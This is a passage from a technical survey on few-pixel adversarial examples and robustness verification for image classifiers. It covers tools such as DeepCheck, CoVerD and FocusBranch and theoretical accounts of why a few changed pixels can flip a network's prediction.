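*Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Wang and colleagues, 2018) describes DeepCheck, a program that tests the pixels of an image one at a time. The researchers applied it to a network with 784 inputs and four layers of ten units, close in size to the networks that Bassan and Katz tested. The network was 92% accurate on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The researchers used ten of its training images, one for each digit from 0 to 9.

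Each unit in this network outputs zero if its input is negative and passes the input through unchanged if it is positive. An image therefore switches some units on and leaves others off. As long as this pattern stays the same, the score of each class is a linear function of the pixels. To test a pixel, DeepCheck fixes the other 783 at their original values and treats this pixel's value as an unknown, x. It requires x to lie in the allowed range, every unit to stay on or off as before, and some other class to get the highest score. These conditions are all linear inequalities in x, so a solver can find a value that meets them or prove that there is none.

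| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singletons found among all 784 pixels | 25 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 36 | 1 | 47 | 2 | 3 |
| Two-pixel attacks without a known singleton, from 741 pairs tested | 60 | 87 | 10 | 55 | 114 | 100 | 186 | 75 | 36 | 96 |

Every digit had at least one singleton, but half had three or fewer. The 126 singletons made up 1.6% of the pixels tested and lay on or very near the strokes of the digits. The true numbers may be higher, because DeepCheck checks only changes that keep the same units on and off, so it would miss a pixel that changes the answer by switching a unit.

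The search for pairs was much less complete. An image of 784 pixels has 306,936 pairs, and Gopinath and colleagues tested only the 741 among the 39 pixels ranked highest by importance (the pixel's value multiplied by its effect on the winning class's score). That ranking is an imperfect guide, since the top 39 pixels included only 60 of the 126 singletons, and for the 7 they included 19 of 47.

The table's last row gives only approximate counts of contrastive pairs. For the 6, the researchers report 287 two-pixel attacks, of which 101 use its one known singleton. Only 38 of the tested pairs contain that pixel, so the researchers must have counted a pair once for each wrong answer it could produce. This doesn't affect the six digits whose attacks all led to the same wrong answer. Their counts range from 10 to 114. Some of these pairs may also contain a singleton that DeepCheck missed, which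 would make them contrastive examples but not contrastive pairs as defined here.

An image with very few singletons can still have many pairs. The image of the 3 had one singleton and 55 pairs that did not include it. How much such pairs raise the bound on explanation size depends on how much they overlap, since one pixel could belong to many of them.

### Random changes to random pixels

Su and colleagues did not count singletons, but one of their comparisons gives a rough idea of how common they are. They replaced their guided search with random trials, each changing one random pixel to a random colour. On the Kaggle images, random trials changed the answer for 49.7% of the images with the all-convolutional network, 41.7% with a network called Network in Network, and 15.6% with VGG16, compared with 68.7%, 72.9% and 63.5% for the guided search.

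What this implies depends on the number of trials, and the paper gives two figures: 100 random changes per image, and 80,000 runs of the network. If a share p of all possible one-pixel changes works, then n random trials succeed with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For an even chance of success in 100 trials, p has to be about 0.7%. That requires at least 7 singletons among the 1,024 pixels, and more if only some colours work at each pixel. For an even chance in 80,000 trials, p only has to be about 1 in 115,000. A single pixel is enough for that, even if less than 1% of its colours work. So the same success rate could mean that singletons are fairly plentiful or that an image has just one.

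Images also differ in how many singletons they have. A success rate of 49.7% could arise because half of the images have many and the rest have none. Su and colleagues call the vulnerable pixels "quite common" for the first two networks but not for VGG16. With VGG16, nearly half of the images had a singleton that the guided search could find and random trials could not. This means that many images had singletons, but few one-pixel changes worked on any one image.

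A later experiment is easier to interpret. In *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, Vargas and Su (2019) attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, counting only those the network had classified correctly. They found a singleton for 1,638 images with a ResNet and for 2,934 with LeNet, a much simpler network. For each of these images, they then made the same change at a randomly chosen pixel instead. This changed the network's answer 3.1% of the time for the ResNet and 4.9% for LeNet.

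Those percentages mean that this particular change works at an average of about 32 and 50 pixels per image. Other colours might work at other pixels, so the average number of singletons could be higher. But a few very easy images may account for much of the average.

The singletons also cluster. When Vargas and Su moved the change to one of the eight pixels next to the original, it still altered the classification 31.3% of the time for the ResNet and 33.1% for LeNet. They attribute this to the convolutional layers, where each unit takes its input from a small patch of the image, so neighbouring pixels feed many of the same units. An explanation for such an image has to include every pixel in the cluster.

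### When a search finds nothing

If a search fails to find a contrastive example of at most t pixels, the image may still have one. A proof that none exists has to cover every set of t pixels and every value they can take. If none exists, researchers describe the network as robust to t-pixel changes at that input.

When an input is small, a computer can test every one-pixel change. A greyscale digit with 256 shades per pixel allows about 200,000 such changes, but a CIFAR-10 image allows about 17 billion, and a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels about 840 billion. *One Pixel Adversarial Attacks via Sketched Programs* (2023) includes ImageNet networks, but its method is designed to find an attack with as few runs of the network as possible, not to count the pixels that allow an attack or to show that there are none.

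A proof that an input has no contrastive example of t pixels also proves that any set of all but t of its pixels is an explanation. If no three pixels of a digit form a contrastive example, for instance, then any 781 of its 784 pixels form an explanation, because changing the other three cannot change the answer. This is a weak guarantee. A proof that allows each pixel its full range also holds for any narrower range.

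### Covering many small sets with fewer blocks

Such a proof quickly gets harder as t grows. A digit of 784 pixels has 306,936 sets of two pixels, 80 million sets of three, 15.6 billion sets of four and 2.4 trillion sets of five, so checking them one by one soon becomes impossible.

Checking larger sets avoids this problem. If a verifier proves that the answer stays the same however the pixels in a block of 50 vary, it also proves the same for every smaller set inside that block. The task is then to choose blocks so that every set of t pixels lies inside at least one of them. Mathematicians call such a collection a covering design.

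Take an image with seven pixels, numbered 1 to 7, and let t be 2. There are 21 pairs, and these seven blocks of three cover all of them:

{1,2,3}, {1,4,5}, {1,6,7}, {2,4,6}, {2,5,7}, {3,4,7}, {3,5,6}

For example, the pair {4,7} lies in the block {3,4,7}. If the verifier proves all seven blocks safe, no pair is contrastive, and this takes seven checks instead of 21.

Suppose the verifier proves six of the blocks safe but fails on {2,4,6}. The block may contain a contrastive pair, or the answer may change only when all three pixels change. It is also possible that the verifier, which in these systems is a fast program that sometimes returns no answer, was not precise enough. The next step is to split the block into {2,4}, {2,6} and {4,6} and check each pair. If the fast program also fails on {2,4}, a slower, exact solver either proves that pair safe or returns an altered image, which is a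 contrastive example. If all three pairs are safe, the whole proof takes ten checks by the fast program and perhaps a few by the slow one.

Larger blocks cover more sets, so fewer are needed, but they let more pixels change at once, which makes the proof more likely to fail. In one four-pixel proof for a real image, *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) used 292,561 blocks in the first round instead of 15.6 billion sets, and the proof took about 23 minutes.

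If all 100 pixels in one of these blocks can vary freely without changing the answer, the other 684 pixels of the digit form an explanation.

### From Calzone to FocusBranch

*Deep Learning Robustness Verification for Few-Pixel Attacks* (Shapira, Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen, 2023) introduced this approach in a program called Calzone. Before starting a proof, Calzone tests sample blocks of each size to estimate how often the fast verifier succeeds and how long it takes. It then calculates which sizes should minimize the total time. Calzone handles up to five pixels, usually within minutes, though the hardest cases take hours.

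*Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) reports exact one-pixel results from Calzone for eight networks, using the first 100 test images for each. The five MNIST networks together classified 487 images correctly, and 14 of these had a contrastive singleton. On Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothing in the same format, 8 of 83 images had one for the first network and 3 of 86 for the second. For the one CIFAR-10 network, 9 of 70 images had one.

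These numbers are very different from DeepCheck's, which found a singleton in all ten digits it examined. That is a small sample, but differences between the networks probably matter more. Six of the eight networks here have names indicating that they were trained to resist attacks. But such training can't be the whole reason, because an MNIST network without that label had no singleton for 95 of its 98 correctly classified images. DeepCheck's network was also far smaller and less accurate. If tiny networks do have more singletons, results from them are a poor guide to how many larger networks have.

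CoVerD, the program in the 2024 paper, improved on Calzone by allowing blocks of different sizes in the same cover and by estimating in advance which cover would be quickest to check. It was 2.8 times as fast as Calzone for four pixels and 5.1 times as fast for five. It completed 73% of a harder group of cases within five hours, and it proved some images safe against six-pixel changes in at most 42 minutes.

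Both programs allow every pixel in a block to change at once, although an attacker may change only t of them. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen tightened the bounds by applying this limit. In their example, a unit has the value 3.95, and three inputs can lower it by at most 1.4, 3 and 11.55. If all three can change, the lowest possible value is −12. If only two can, it is −10.6, because only the two largest reductions count. Using this slightly tighter bound in the rest of the example network completes a proof that otherwise fails.

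The calculation can also treat the entire image as one block, but it is then usually too imprecise. It proved none of the CIFAR-10 or Fashion-MNIST images safe, even for one-pixel changes. It worked well on CoVerD's smaller blocks, making the program between 1.24 and 7.07 times as fast on its hardest cases.

*FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) added a way to start from fewer pixels than t. If t is 4, for example, FocusBranch can pick two pixels, say 1 and 3, and try to prove that the answer stays the same when both change along with any two others. One successful proof covers all 305,371 sets of four that contain pixels 1 and 3. If the proof fails, the program adds a third pixel and tries again for each possible choice of that pixel. It can also use covering designs as before, and it samples both methods on each image to predict which will be faster.

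Deng and colleagues compared the three newest programs on eleven smaller networks, for changes of up to five pixels, with a limit of 30 minutes per image. FocusBranch proved 641 of 740 cases, the improved CoVerD 375 and the original CoVerD 100. The limit puts CoVerD at a disadvantage, since its developers had allowed it five hours. FocusBranch's successful proofs took an average of 75 seconds for fully connected networks and 151 seconds for convolutional ones, on four powerful graphics processors.

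### What the proofs settle

The 740 cases leave out every image for which Deng and colleagues had already found an attack of at most five pixels using σ-zero, the program of Cinà and colleagues. The eleven networks, nine for MNIST and two for Fashion-MNIST, had between 384 and 4,504 units. Each received 100 images, and together they classified 1,058 correctly, including the images left out of the 740 cases.

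| Pixels that may change | Contrastive example already known | Proved to have none | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 | 118 (11%) | 940 (89%) | 0 |
| Up to 4 | 209 (20%) | 839 (79%) | 10 (1%) |
| Up to 5 | 318 (30%) | 641 (61%) | 99 (9%) |
| Up to 6 | 412 (39%) | 367 (35%) | 279 (26%) |

(The last column may include images for which FocusBranch itself found a contrastive example.)

Every case is settled for three pixels, and the proofs took less than 17 seconds on average for each network. In 89% of the cases, the smallest contrastive example has at least four pixels, so the bounding algorithm of Bassan and Katz has no singletons or pairs to use. This share was 91% for the five networks trained against few-pixel changes and 87% for the other six, so that training accounts for little of the result.

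Colour images probably have more small contrastive examples. Deng and colleagues tested one CIFAR-10 network on ten images, and it classified nine correctly. Four of the nine had a known contrastive example of at most three pixels, FocusBranch proved that four others had none that small, and the last is undecided. Nine images are too few for a reliable percentage, but the attacks on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks also suggest that colour images have more small contrastive examples.

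No comparable proofs exist for full-sized photographs. The size of the network is a greater obstacle than the number of pairs. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 1.3 billion pairs of pixels, far fewer than the 15.6 billion sets of four that FocusBranch can rule out for a digit. The largest network that Deng and colleagues tried had 34,688 units, and they ran FocusBranch on it for only ten digits and at most three pixels. It proved eight of the nine correctly classified digits safe, taking about 13 minutes each on average. For this network and the CIFAR-10 one, FocusBranch's fast estimates were so imprecise that it had to rely heavily on the slow exact solver, even for three pixels.

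## Why a few coordinates can steer a piecewise linear network

Proofs that cover every small set of pixels are infeasible for large networks, so a general reason to expect small contrastive examples in them would be useful. In *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019) argued that changing about m input numbers is usually enough to steer a network with m classes to any chosen class, regardless of its depth. Such a change is targeted, whereas a contrastive example may produce any class other than the original.

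The argument is about networks of ReLUs, like the network that Gopinath and colleagues tested. Such a network is piecewise linear, meaning that its scores follow one linear formula until a unit switches on or off.

### Crossing several hyperplanes at once

Shamir and colleagues begin with something simpler than a network. A hyperplane divides an n-dimensional space in two, as a line divides a plane. Hyperplane i consists of the points x where

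aᵢ₁x₁ + aᵢ₂x₂ + … + aᵢₙxₙ + bᵢ = 0

The left-hand side is positive on one side of the hyperplane and negative on the other. With m hyperplanes, every point has a list of m signs, and the points that share a list form a cell. Twenty hyperplanes can create about a million (2²⁰) cells, and a classifier can assign a class to each.

Let M be the matrix of the weights aᵢⱼ, with one row for each hyperplane and one column for each input. Raising input j by t adds t times column j to the m expressions. Suppose three expressions have the values 2, −1 and 4, the target cell has the signs −, + and +, and one input has the column (−1, 2, 0.5). Raising this input by 3 changes the values to −1, 5 and 5.5, which puts the point in the target cell.

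The same works for a combination of k columns. If d is a change to k inputs, and c is its size, then

M(x + cd) + b = (Mx + b) + cMd

When c is large enough, the last term outweighs the starting values, so the signs are those of Md. Changing k inputs is therefore enough whenever some combination of k columns has the signs of the target cell. Shamir and colleagues prove this step without assuming anything about the weights.

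### One input or two

To estimate how often such a combination exists, they assume that the signs in M are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. Each column then has one of 2ᵐ equally likely sign patterns, so a column with the right pattern probably exists once n exceeds 2ᵐ. For 20 hyperplanes, that takes about a million inputs.

Two columns, g and h, do much better. Their combinations have the form ug + vh, and the sign in row i flips where ugᵢ + vhᵢ = 0. On a graph of u against v, this is a line through the origin. The m rows give m lines, which cut the graph into 2m wedges, each with its own sign pattern. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of columns, so together they produce about n²m patterns. Setting this equal to 2ᵐ gives

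n ≈ √(2ᵐ/m)

For 20 hyperplanes, this is 229, which Shamir and colleagues round to 250.

Each pair provably reaches 2m patterns, but the estimate also assumes that different pairs reach patterns independently, which isn't true. With 250 inputs, independent pairs would cover about 70% of the million patterns. In a simulation, the pairs covered about 35%. Much of the overlap comes from pairs that share a column. If the shared column is g, combinations that are mostly g have either g's own pattern or, slightly further from g, a pattern that differs from it in one sign. Only 20 patterns differ from g's in one sign, and all 249 pairs that include g pass through them. Coverage rises quickly towards 100% with more inputs.

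Under the same assumption, the general estimate is that changing k inputs is enough to reach a particular cell once n exceeds 2^(m/k)/m^((k−1)/k). This threshold grows quickly with m, the number of hyperplanes. For 40 hyperplanes, two inputs are enough only if n is at least about 166,000, which is more than the 150,528 numbers in an ImageNet photograph. The first layer of a real network often has hundreds of units, each with its own hyperplane, so reaching a particular cell by changing two inputs is infeasible. However, a class may cover a vast number of cells, and reaching any one of them is enough.

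### Following a path through a deep network

For deep networks, Shamir and colleagues use a different argument. The network maps n input coordinates to m scores, one per class, and chooses the class with the highest score. Let x be a picture of a 7, and let y be any picture that the network classifies as a 3. They look for an input z that differs from x in only m coordinates but has exactly the same scores as y.

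Blending x gradually into y makes the scores trace a path of straight segments, with a bend wherever a ReLU switches on or off. The algorithm then returns to x, chooses m inputs, freezes the rest, and tries to make the scores follow the same path by changing only those m. Close to the current point, an m × m matrix describes how the scores respond to the free inputs. If the matrix is invertible, its inverse gives the direction to move those inputs. The algorithm moves that way until the path bends or a ReLU switches, then calculates a new matrix and continues.

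The procedure may adjust the same inputs thousands of times, but each still counts as one changed input because the network's output depends only on the final values. The argument therefore works for the number of changed inputs but fails for measures that add up the sizes of the changes, since many tiny steps could take z a long way from x.

With exactly m free inputs, the algorithm can get stuck at a boundary where a ReLU switches. The step computed from the near side's matrix may move the inputs across the boundary, and the step computed from the far side's matrix then moves them straight back. With m + 1 free inputs, the far side's linear formula gives the desired scores along a line of points instead of at a single point. Unless that line is parallel to the boundary, part of it lies on the far side, and the algorithm can avoid getting stuck by moving toward a random point there.

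Shamir and colleagues tested this on MNIST digits, using a network with one hidden layer of 256 units and 95.72% accuracy. There are ten classes, so the predicted number of pixels is 11. They chose the 11 pixels, out of 784, that varied most across the training images. By changing only these, they made the network classify a 7 as each of the other nine digits. The scores for the altered 7 matched those of the target image to two decimal places. Many of the 1,000 random runs failed, and the algorithm found no successful changes when limited to 10 pixels.

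The failure with 10 pixels fits the prediction, but it doesn't prove that 10 are too few. The algorithm tries to reproduce all ten scores exactly, whereas changing the answer to a 3 only requires the score for 3 to be the highest.

### Where the argument can fail

Every matrix along the way must be invertible. Shamir and colleagues note that a random real matrix is invertible with probability 1, but an inactive ReLU outputs zero. If fewer than m units are active in some layer, the m scores cannot vary independently and the matrix has no inverse. The network that Gopinath and colleagues examined had ten classes and ten units per layer, so a single inactive unit in a hidden layer would break the argument. A layer of 256 units is much less likely to have fewer than ten active.

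The larger gap is that the algorithm might not converge, instead taking an endless series of ever smaller steps towards a point short of its target. Shamir and colleagues left this possibility open, and no proof can exclude it for every network. Suppose a network has 100 inputs, all equal to 1, and adds up their absolute values, using two ReLUs per input. It outputs "high" if the total is above 50 and "low" otherwise. Since there is only one score, the argument implies that changing two inputs is enough to change the output. But changing one input can lower the total by at most 1, so going from 100 to 50 takes 50 inputs, whatever values the inputs can take. This network is specially built, and Shamir and colleagues set out to describe typical cases, but it shows that changing m + 1 inputs is not enough for every piecewise linear network.

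### What limits on pixel values change

This argument lets inputs take any real value, but pixel values are bounded. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) illustrates how much this matters with a linear classifier that has d inputs between −1 and 1, no weight larger than 1/√d, and a score of at least 1 on the original input. The classifier's answer changes when the score falls below 0. Changing k inputs by at most Δ each lowers the score by at most kΔ/√d, so kΔ must be at least √d to change the answer.

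For a digit with 784 pixels, a single pixel would have to move by √d = 28, but its range is only 2 wide, so at least 14 pixels must change. For a photograph with 150,528 input values, the minimum is 194. This minimum grows with the square root of the number of inputs, as does the number of changes in a theorem that holds for any classifier with bounded inputs.

If inputs can take unlimited values, the algorithm can in theory use any m + 1 of them. If every set of 11 pixels in a digit could change the answer, then no set that left out 11 pixels would be an explanation, and every explanation would contain at least 774 of the 784. Approximating the minimum explanation very closely would then be easy, but the result would be useless to a reader. With real pixels, however, a verifier can often show that dozens of them, all varying at once, cannot change the answer, and the covering proofs for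 digits are practical only because of this. The MNIST experiment used the 11 pixels that varied most, so it did not test whether every set of 11 would work.

The m + 1 prediction also doesn't explain the singletons and pairs that Bassan and Katz's bounding algorithm requires. For CIFAR-10, m + 1 is 11 input numbers, which would fit into four colour pixels. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, it is 1,001, which would need at least 334 pixels. Attacks on an ordinary ImageNet network usually succeeded with at most 20 pixels, or 60 numbers. This is consistent with the theory because those attacks accepted any wrong class, so only one rival score had to overtake the original. But something other than the number of classes must explain why such small sets work.

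By the same argument, training a network to resist attacks should make no difference, because the network is still piecewise linear and has the same number of classes. However, the CIFAR-10 attacks showed that such training does help when pixel values are bounded.

### Random networks and short distances

Daniely and Schacham measured the size of a change by its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, rather than by the number of inputs changed. They studied ReLU networks with random weights in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. They proved that, for most such networks and most inputs x, an input with a different answer lies within a distance of about ‖x‖/√d, ignoring logarithmic factors, where ‖x‖ is the length of x. A random network's score is typically close to zero and its slope stays substantial near x, so following the slope a short distance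 changes the score's sign.

For digits scaled to a length of 28, the predicted distance is about 1. Daniely and Schacham also trained networks to tell odd digits from even ones, and for most images they found an altered version a few units away that the network classified differently.

*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) extends the result to a much wider range of layer widths and attributes it to random networks being very close to linear. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves a version for random convolutional networks, where one step of gradient descent is enough to find the perturbation. The proof requires smooth units instead of ReLUs.

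These theorems do not limit the number of features that change. A short step can alter every pixel slightly, in which case the contrastive example is the whole image. Another problem is that trained networks are not random, as Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) point out in *Adversarial Examples in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*.

### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir later offered a second account, based on what training does to a network. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) starts from the fact that natural images occupy very little of the space of possible images. They lie on or near a manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it.

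One can picture the surface as a sheet of paper floating in a room, with clusters of red and blue dots for two image classes. When Shamir and colleagues trained a small network on data of this kind, the boundary between the classes lay almost flat against the paper, rather than standing upright between the clusters as one might guess. Shallow dimples took it below the red clusters and above the blue ones. Training first pulled the boundary close to the paper and then formed the dimples. The shortest way to the other class is therefore straight up or down, off the paper, where there are no natural images. This would explain why an altered picture of a cat looks like a cat with noise rather than like the new class.

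To test the idea on real images, they approximated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. They compared ordinary attacks with attacks that could move only along the surface or only away from it.

| Images | Input numbers | Dimensions of the approximate surface | Distance needed along the surface, compared with an ordinary attack | Distance needed away from the surface, compared with an ordinary attack |
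|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 16 | 3.6 times | 1.03 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 128 | 6.2 times | 1.01 times |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 3,584 | 5.7 times | 1.02 times |

These distances are stronger evidence for the model than the finding that ordinary attacks move almost perpendicular to the surface, because nearly every direction is almost perpendicular to a surface with so few dimensions. On MNIST and ImageNet, the attacks stayed slightly closer to the surface than random directions would.

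Later work supports parts of the model and challenges others. Melamed and colleagues proved a simple case, in which the data lie on a flat surface and the network has two layers. In this case, training adjusts the first layer's weights only in directions in which the data vary. The weights keep their random starting values in all other directions, such as a pixel that is black in every training image, and a small step in one of them can change the network's answer. Such directions are probably not the main source of singletons in digits, though, because DeepCheck found singletons on or very near the strokes.

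*Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) reports that attacks along an approximate surface succeeded more often than attacks away from it. This is hard to reconcile with the table, although both papers used approximations of the surface, and success rates and distances measure different things. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, object that the model does not rigorously explain why networks withstand random noise so well. They took CIFAR-10 test images whose class an attack could change and tried 2,000 random changes on each, up to five times as large as the attack's. Only 2.6% of the images changed class.

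The model also implies that training against attacks deepens the dimples, which moves the boundary away from the images but makes it bend more sharply. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured the boundary around 100 CIFAR-10 images and found that this training moved the boundary away but also flattened it. The sides of a dimple could still be steep where they did not measure, but their result counts against the simple version of the model.

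In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied all the images that a network confidently assigns to a class. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, these spread over about 3,060 of the 3,072 input dimensions, compared with about 10 for natural images of a class. A region that large is close to almost any image. Across 18 networks, those that resisted attacks better had regions with fewer dimensions, but even the best had about 250. However, these estimates may partly reflect the weakness they are meant to explain, because each sample starts as random noise and changes only until the network is confident. If a small change is enough, the sample keeps most of the noise's spread.

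### From distance to number of pixels

The dimpled manifold model is about Euclidean distance, but its measurements allow a rough estimate of how many pixels must change. Suppose the boundary near an image is flat and lies at distance r, and the network is equally sensitive to all n input numbers. Changing k of them by Δ each, in the right directions, moves the image kΔ/√n towards the boundary, so the number needed is

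k = r√n/Δ

With values between 0 and 1, the average distance in Shamir and colleagues' experiments was about 0.3 for CIFAR-10 and 0.15 for ImageNet. If every changed number can move by 1, then k is about 17 for CIFAR-10, or six pixels, and about 58 for ImageNet, or 20 pixels. The best attacks on ordinary networks succeeded on most images by changing a similar or smaller number of pixels. The agreement is only approximate because few pixels can move by the full range and real networks are more sensitive to some pixels than others.

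This unevenness makes singletons possible. Under the same assumptions, one pixel can change the answer by itself only if the network is at least about six times as sensitive to it as to an average pixel on CIFAR-10, or about 19 times as sensitive on ImageNet.

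## What high input dimension does and does not guarantee

A photograph has many more pixels to attack than an image of a digit, which is one reason to expect small contrastive examples in networks with large inputs. But the change that flips a prediction can be small in three senses: a tiny change to every feature, a change to a small fraction of the features (which may shrink as inputs grow), or a change to a fixed small number of features, regardless of input size. Bassan and Katz's bounding algorithm needs the third kind, with only one or two features changed. Most theories about high dimension support a weaker claim.

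### The same score with 100 and 10,000 features

A simple classifier takes n features between 0 and 1, multiplies each by a weight of +1 or −1, adds up the results, and outputs "yes" if this score is above a threshold. The margin is the distance between an input's score and the threshold. Altering one feature moves the score by at most 1, so changing the output of an input with margin m requires altering at least m features.

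| Margin | Number of features (n) | Fewest features that can change the answer | Share of all features | Change needed if all features move equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n/10 | 100 | 10 | 10% | 0.1 |
| n/10 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 0.1 |
| √n | 100 | 10 | 10% | 0.1 |
| √n | 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 1 | 0.01% | 0.0001 |

With a margin of n/10, a larger input is no easier to attack in any sense, because the share of features that must change stays at 10% and their number grows. With a margin of √n, increasing n from 100 to 10,000 reduces that share from 10% to 1% but raises the number from 10 to 100. A contrastive example can consist of a single feature only if the margin is 1 or less.

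The margin grows in proportion to n if every feature leans slightly towards the right answer, because the contributions add up. If the features are independent noise, most of the contributions cancel out and the margin is typically of order √n.

Suppose each feature is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and the threshold is the average score. The standard deviation of the score is then √(n/12), which is 2.9 for 100 features and 29 for 10,000. About 27% of inputs lie within 1 of the threshold with 100 features, and about 3% with 10,000. Adding features therefore makes singletons rarer for this classifier, even though there are more features to try.

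If the weights are unequal, a single feature can change the answer even with a margin of 100, as long as its weight is above 100. A singleton contrastive example requires either a small margin or a very influential feature, and having many features doesn't guarantee either one.

### Many tiny changes

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, started from the limited precision of digital images. Many store each value with only 8 bits, which discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier has no good reason to respond to such differences. But suppose a linear score has n weights of average size m, and every feature moves by ε in the direction that raises the score. The score then rises by

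εmn

The change to each feature stays at ε however large n is, but the effect on the score grows with n, so many invisible changes can add up to a large change in the score. In one test, a linear classifier told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Changing every pixel's value by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised the error rate to 99%, although people could still read the digits.

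This argument depends on changing all the features. If only k features may change, the score changes by at most k times the largest weight, regardless of n. The argument also assumes that the margin grows more slowly than n, which isn't true of the margin of n/10. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a similar condition for Euclidean distance: a linear classifier has adversarial examples very close to an input if the margin is much smaller than the length of the weight vector, which is √n when all the weights are +1 or −1.

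Goodfellow and colleagues applied the argument to deep networks because they believed that such networks behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes this, reporting that a line from an image in the direction of an attack crosses more boundaries between linear pieces than a line in a random direction. However, a network's output along a line can have many slight bends and still be nearly straight, so the number of boundaries crossed does not measure how far the network is from linear.

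*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) measured the slopes and found that they closely predicted vulnerability. It also corrected the rate at which vulnerability grows with input dimension. Before training, a unit with n inputs usually has random weights of typical size 1/√n, which keeps signals at a steady strength from layer to layer. With m = 1/√n, the effect of changing every feature by ε grows like ε√n instead of in proportion to n. The paper proved this for a wide range of ReLU networks with random weights, and its experiments found the same growth after training.

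The same result is evidence against singletons, because the network's sensitivity to a typical input number shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. An ImageNet photograph has 49 times as many input numbers as a CIFAR-10 image, so √n is seven times as large. Changing one typical number by a given tiny amount therefore has about a seventh of the effect, although changing all the numbers by that amount has about seven times the effect. Individual pixels could still be exceptions, but Simon-Gabriel and colleagues did not look for them because they studied only attacks that limit the size of the changes.

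### Concentration of measure

Another argument makes no assumptions about the classifier's weights. It uses the Hamming distance, the number of features on which two inputs differ.

About half of all possible sequences of 10,000 coin tosses have at most 5,000 heads. The number of heads has a standard deviation of 50, so 99.9% of sequences have at most 5,150 heads. Each of these is either already in that half or can be moved into it by changing at most 150 tosses, which is 1.5% of the sequence. For sequences of 100 tosses, the same calculation gives 15 changes, or 15%.

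Mathematicians call this concentration of measure, and it holds for sets of any shape. If the n features are independent, then for any set A of inputs, the share of all inputs within k changes of A is at least

1 − e^(−k²/n) / P(A)

where P(A) is the probability that a random input is in A. Since k appears only in k²/n, the formula guarantees little until k is about √n.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, applied this to images with pixel values between 0 and 1. Suppose a classifier assigns class c to at most half of the space of possible images. Let A be the rest of the space. At most a share 2e^(−k²/n) of the space is then more than k changes from A. Real images of class c may be crowded into that share, so let U be their highest density, compared with an even spread over the whole space. The share can contain at most 2Ue^(−k²/n) of the images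 of class c. A random image of class c is therefore either already misclassified or within k changes of a different answer, with a probability of at least

1 − 2Ue^(−k²/n)

For a greyscale image of 227 by 227 pixels, √n is 227. Even in the most favourable case, when U has its lowest possible value of 1, the theorem needs changes to hundreds of pixels. The probability is then at least 26% for 227 changed pixels and at least 99% for 523.

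That case is also unrealistic. When U is 1, the images of the class are random noise, spread evenly over the whole space. The classifier assigns class c to at most half of the space, so it misclassifies at least half of these images before anyone alters them. To classify nearly all of them correctly, U must be at least about 2, and the 99% guarantee then requires 556 pixels.

Real images are far more concentrated. Suppose each pixel in a class's images varied over only half its range, independently of the others. The images would still look like static, but U would be 2ⁿ, and the 99% guarantee would take about 42,900 pixels, or 83% of the image. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that a very large U removes the guarantee, and that U may be infinite if images lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the space. They suggest adding slight noise to the images first, which makes U finite, but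 the half-range example shows that U can still be enormous when the noise covers only part of each pixel's range.

The result in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) requires only that the input features be independent, and their values need not be evenly spread. A feature can be a block such as a whole colour pixel. If a classifier gets 1% of inputs wrong, then 99% of all inputs are within about 3√n feature changes of a mistake, where n is the number of features. That is 98 changes for 1,024 features and 689 for 51,529. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) shows that an efficient algorithm can find such changes, and the number of changes it needs still grows more slowly than n.

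In this theorem, a mistake is an answer that differs from the true class of the altered input. An alteration that changes the true class but not the classifier's answer therefore produces a mistake but not a contrastive example. Mahloujifar and colleagues explain in an appendix how to get similar bounds for changes in the classifier's answer.

The independence assumption is the larger problem, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar. If, in an extreme case, half of all images were completely black and the other half completely white, every black image would differ from every white one in all n pixels, and concentration would guarantee nothing. Shamir and colleagues make the related objection that the natural images of a class may be a tiny part of the region the network assigns to that class. If they lie in the middle of that region, they can be far from its boundary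 even when most of the region is close to it.

Attacks on ordinary ImageNet networks usually succeed by changing at most 20 pixels, far fewer than √n. This is consistent with the theorems, which apply to every possible classifier, including the most robust one. Something about trained networks must therefore explain why so few pixels are enough.

### A classifier that withstands a few changes

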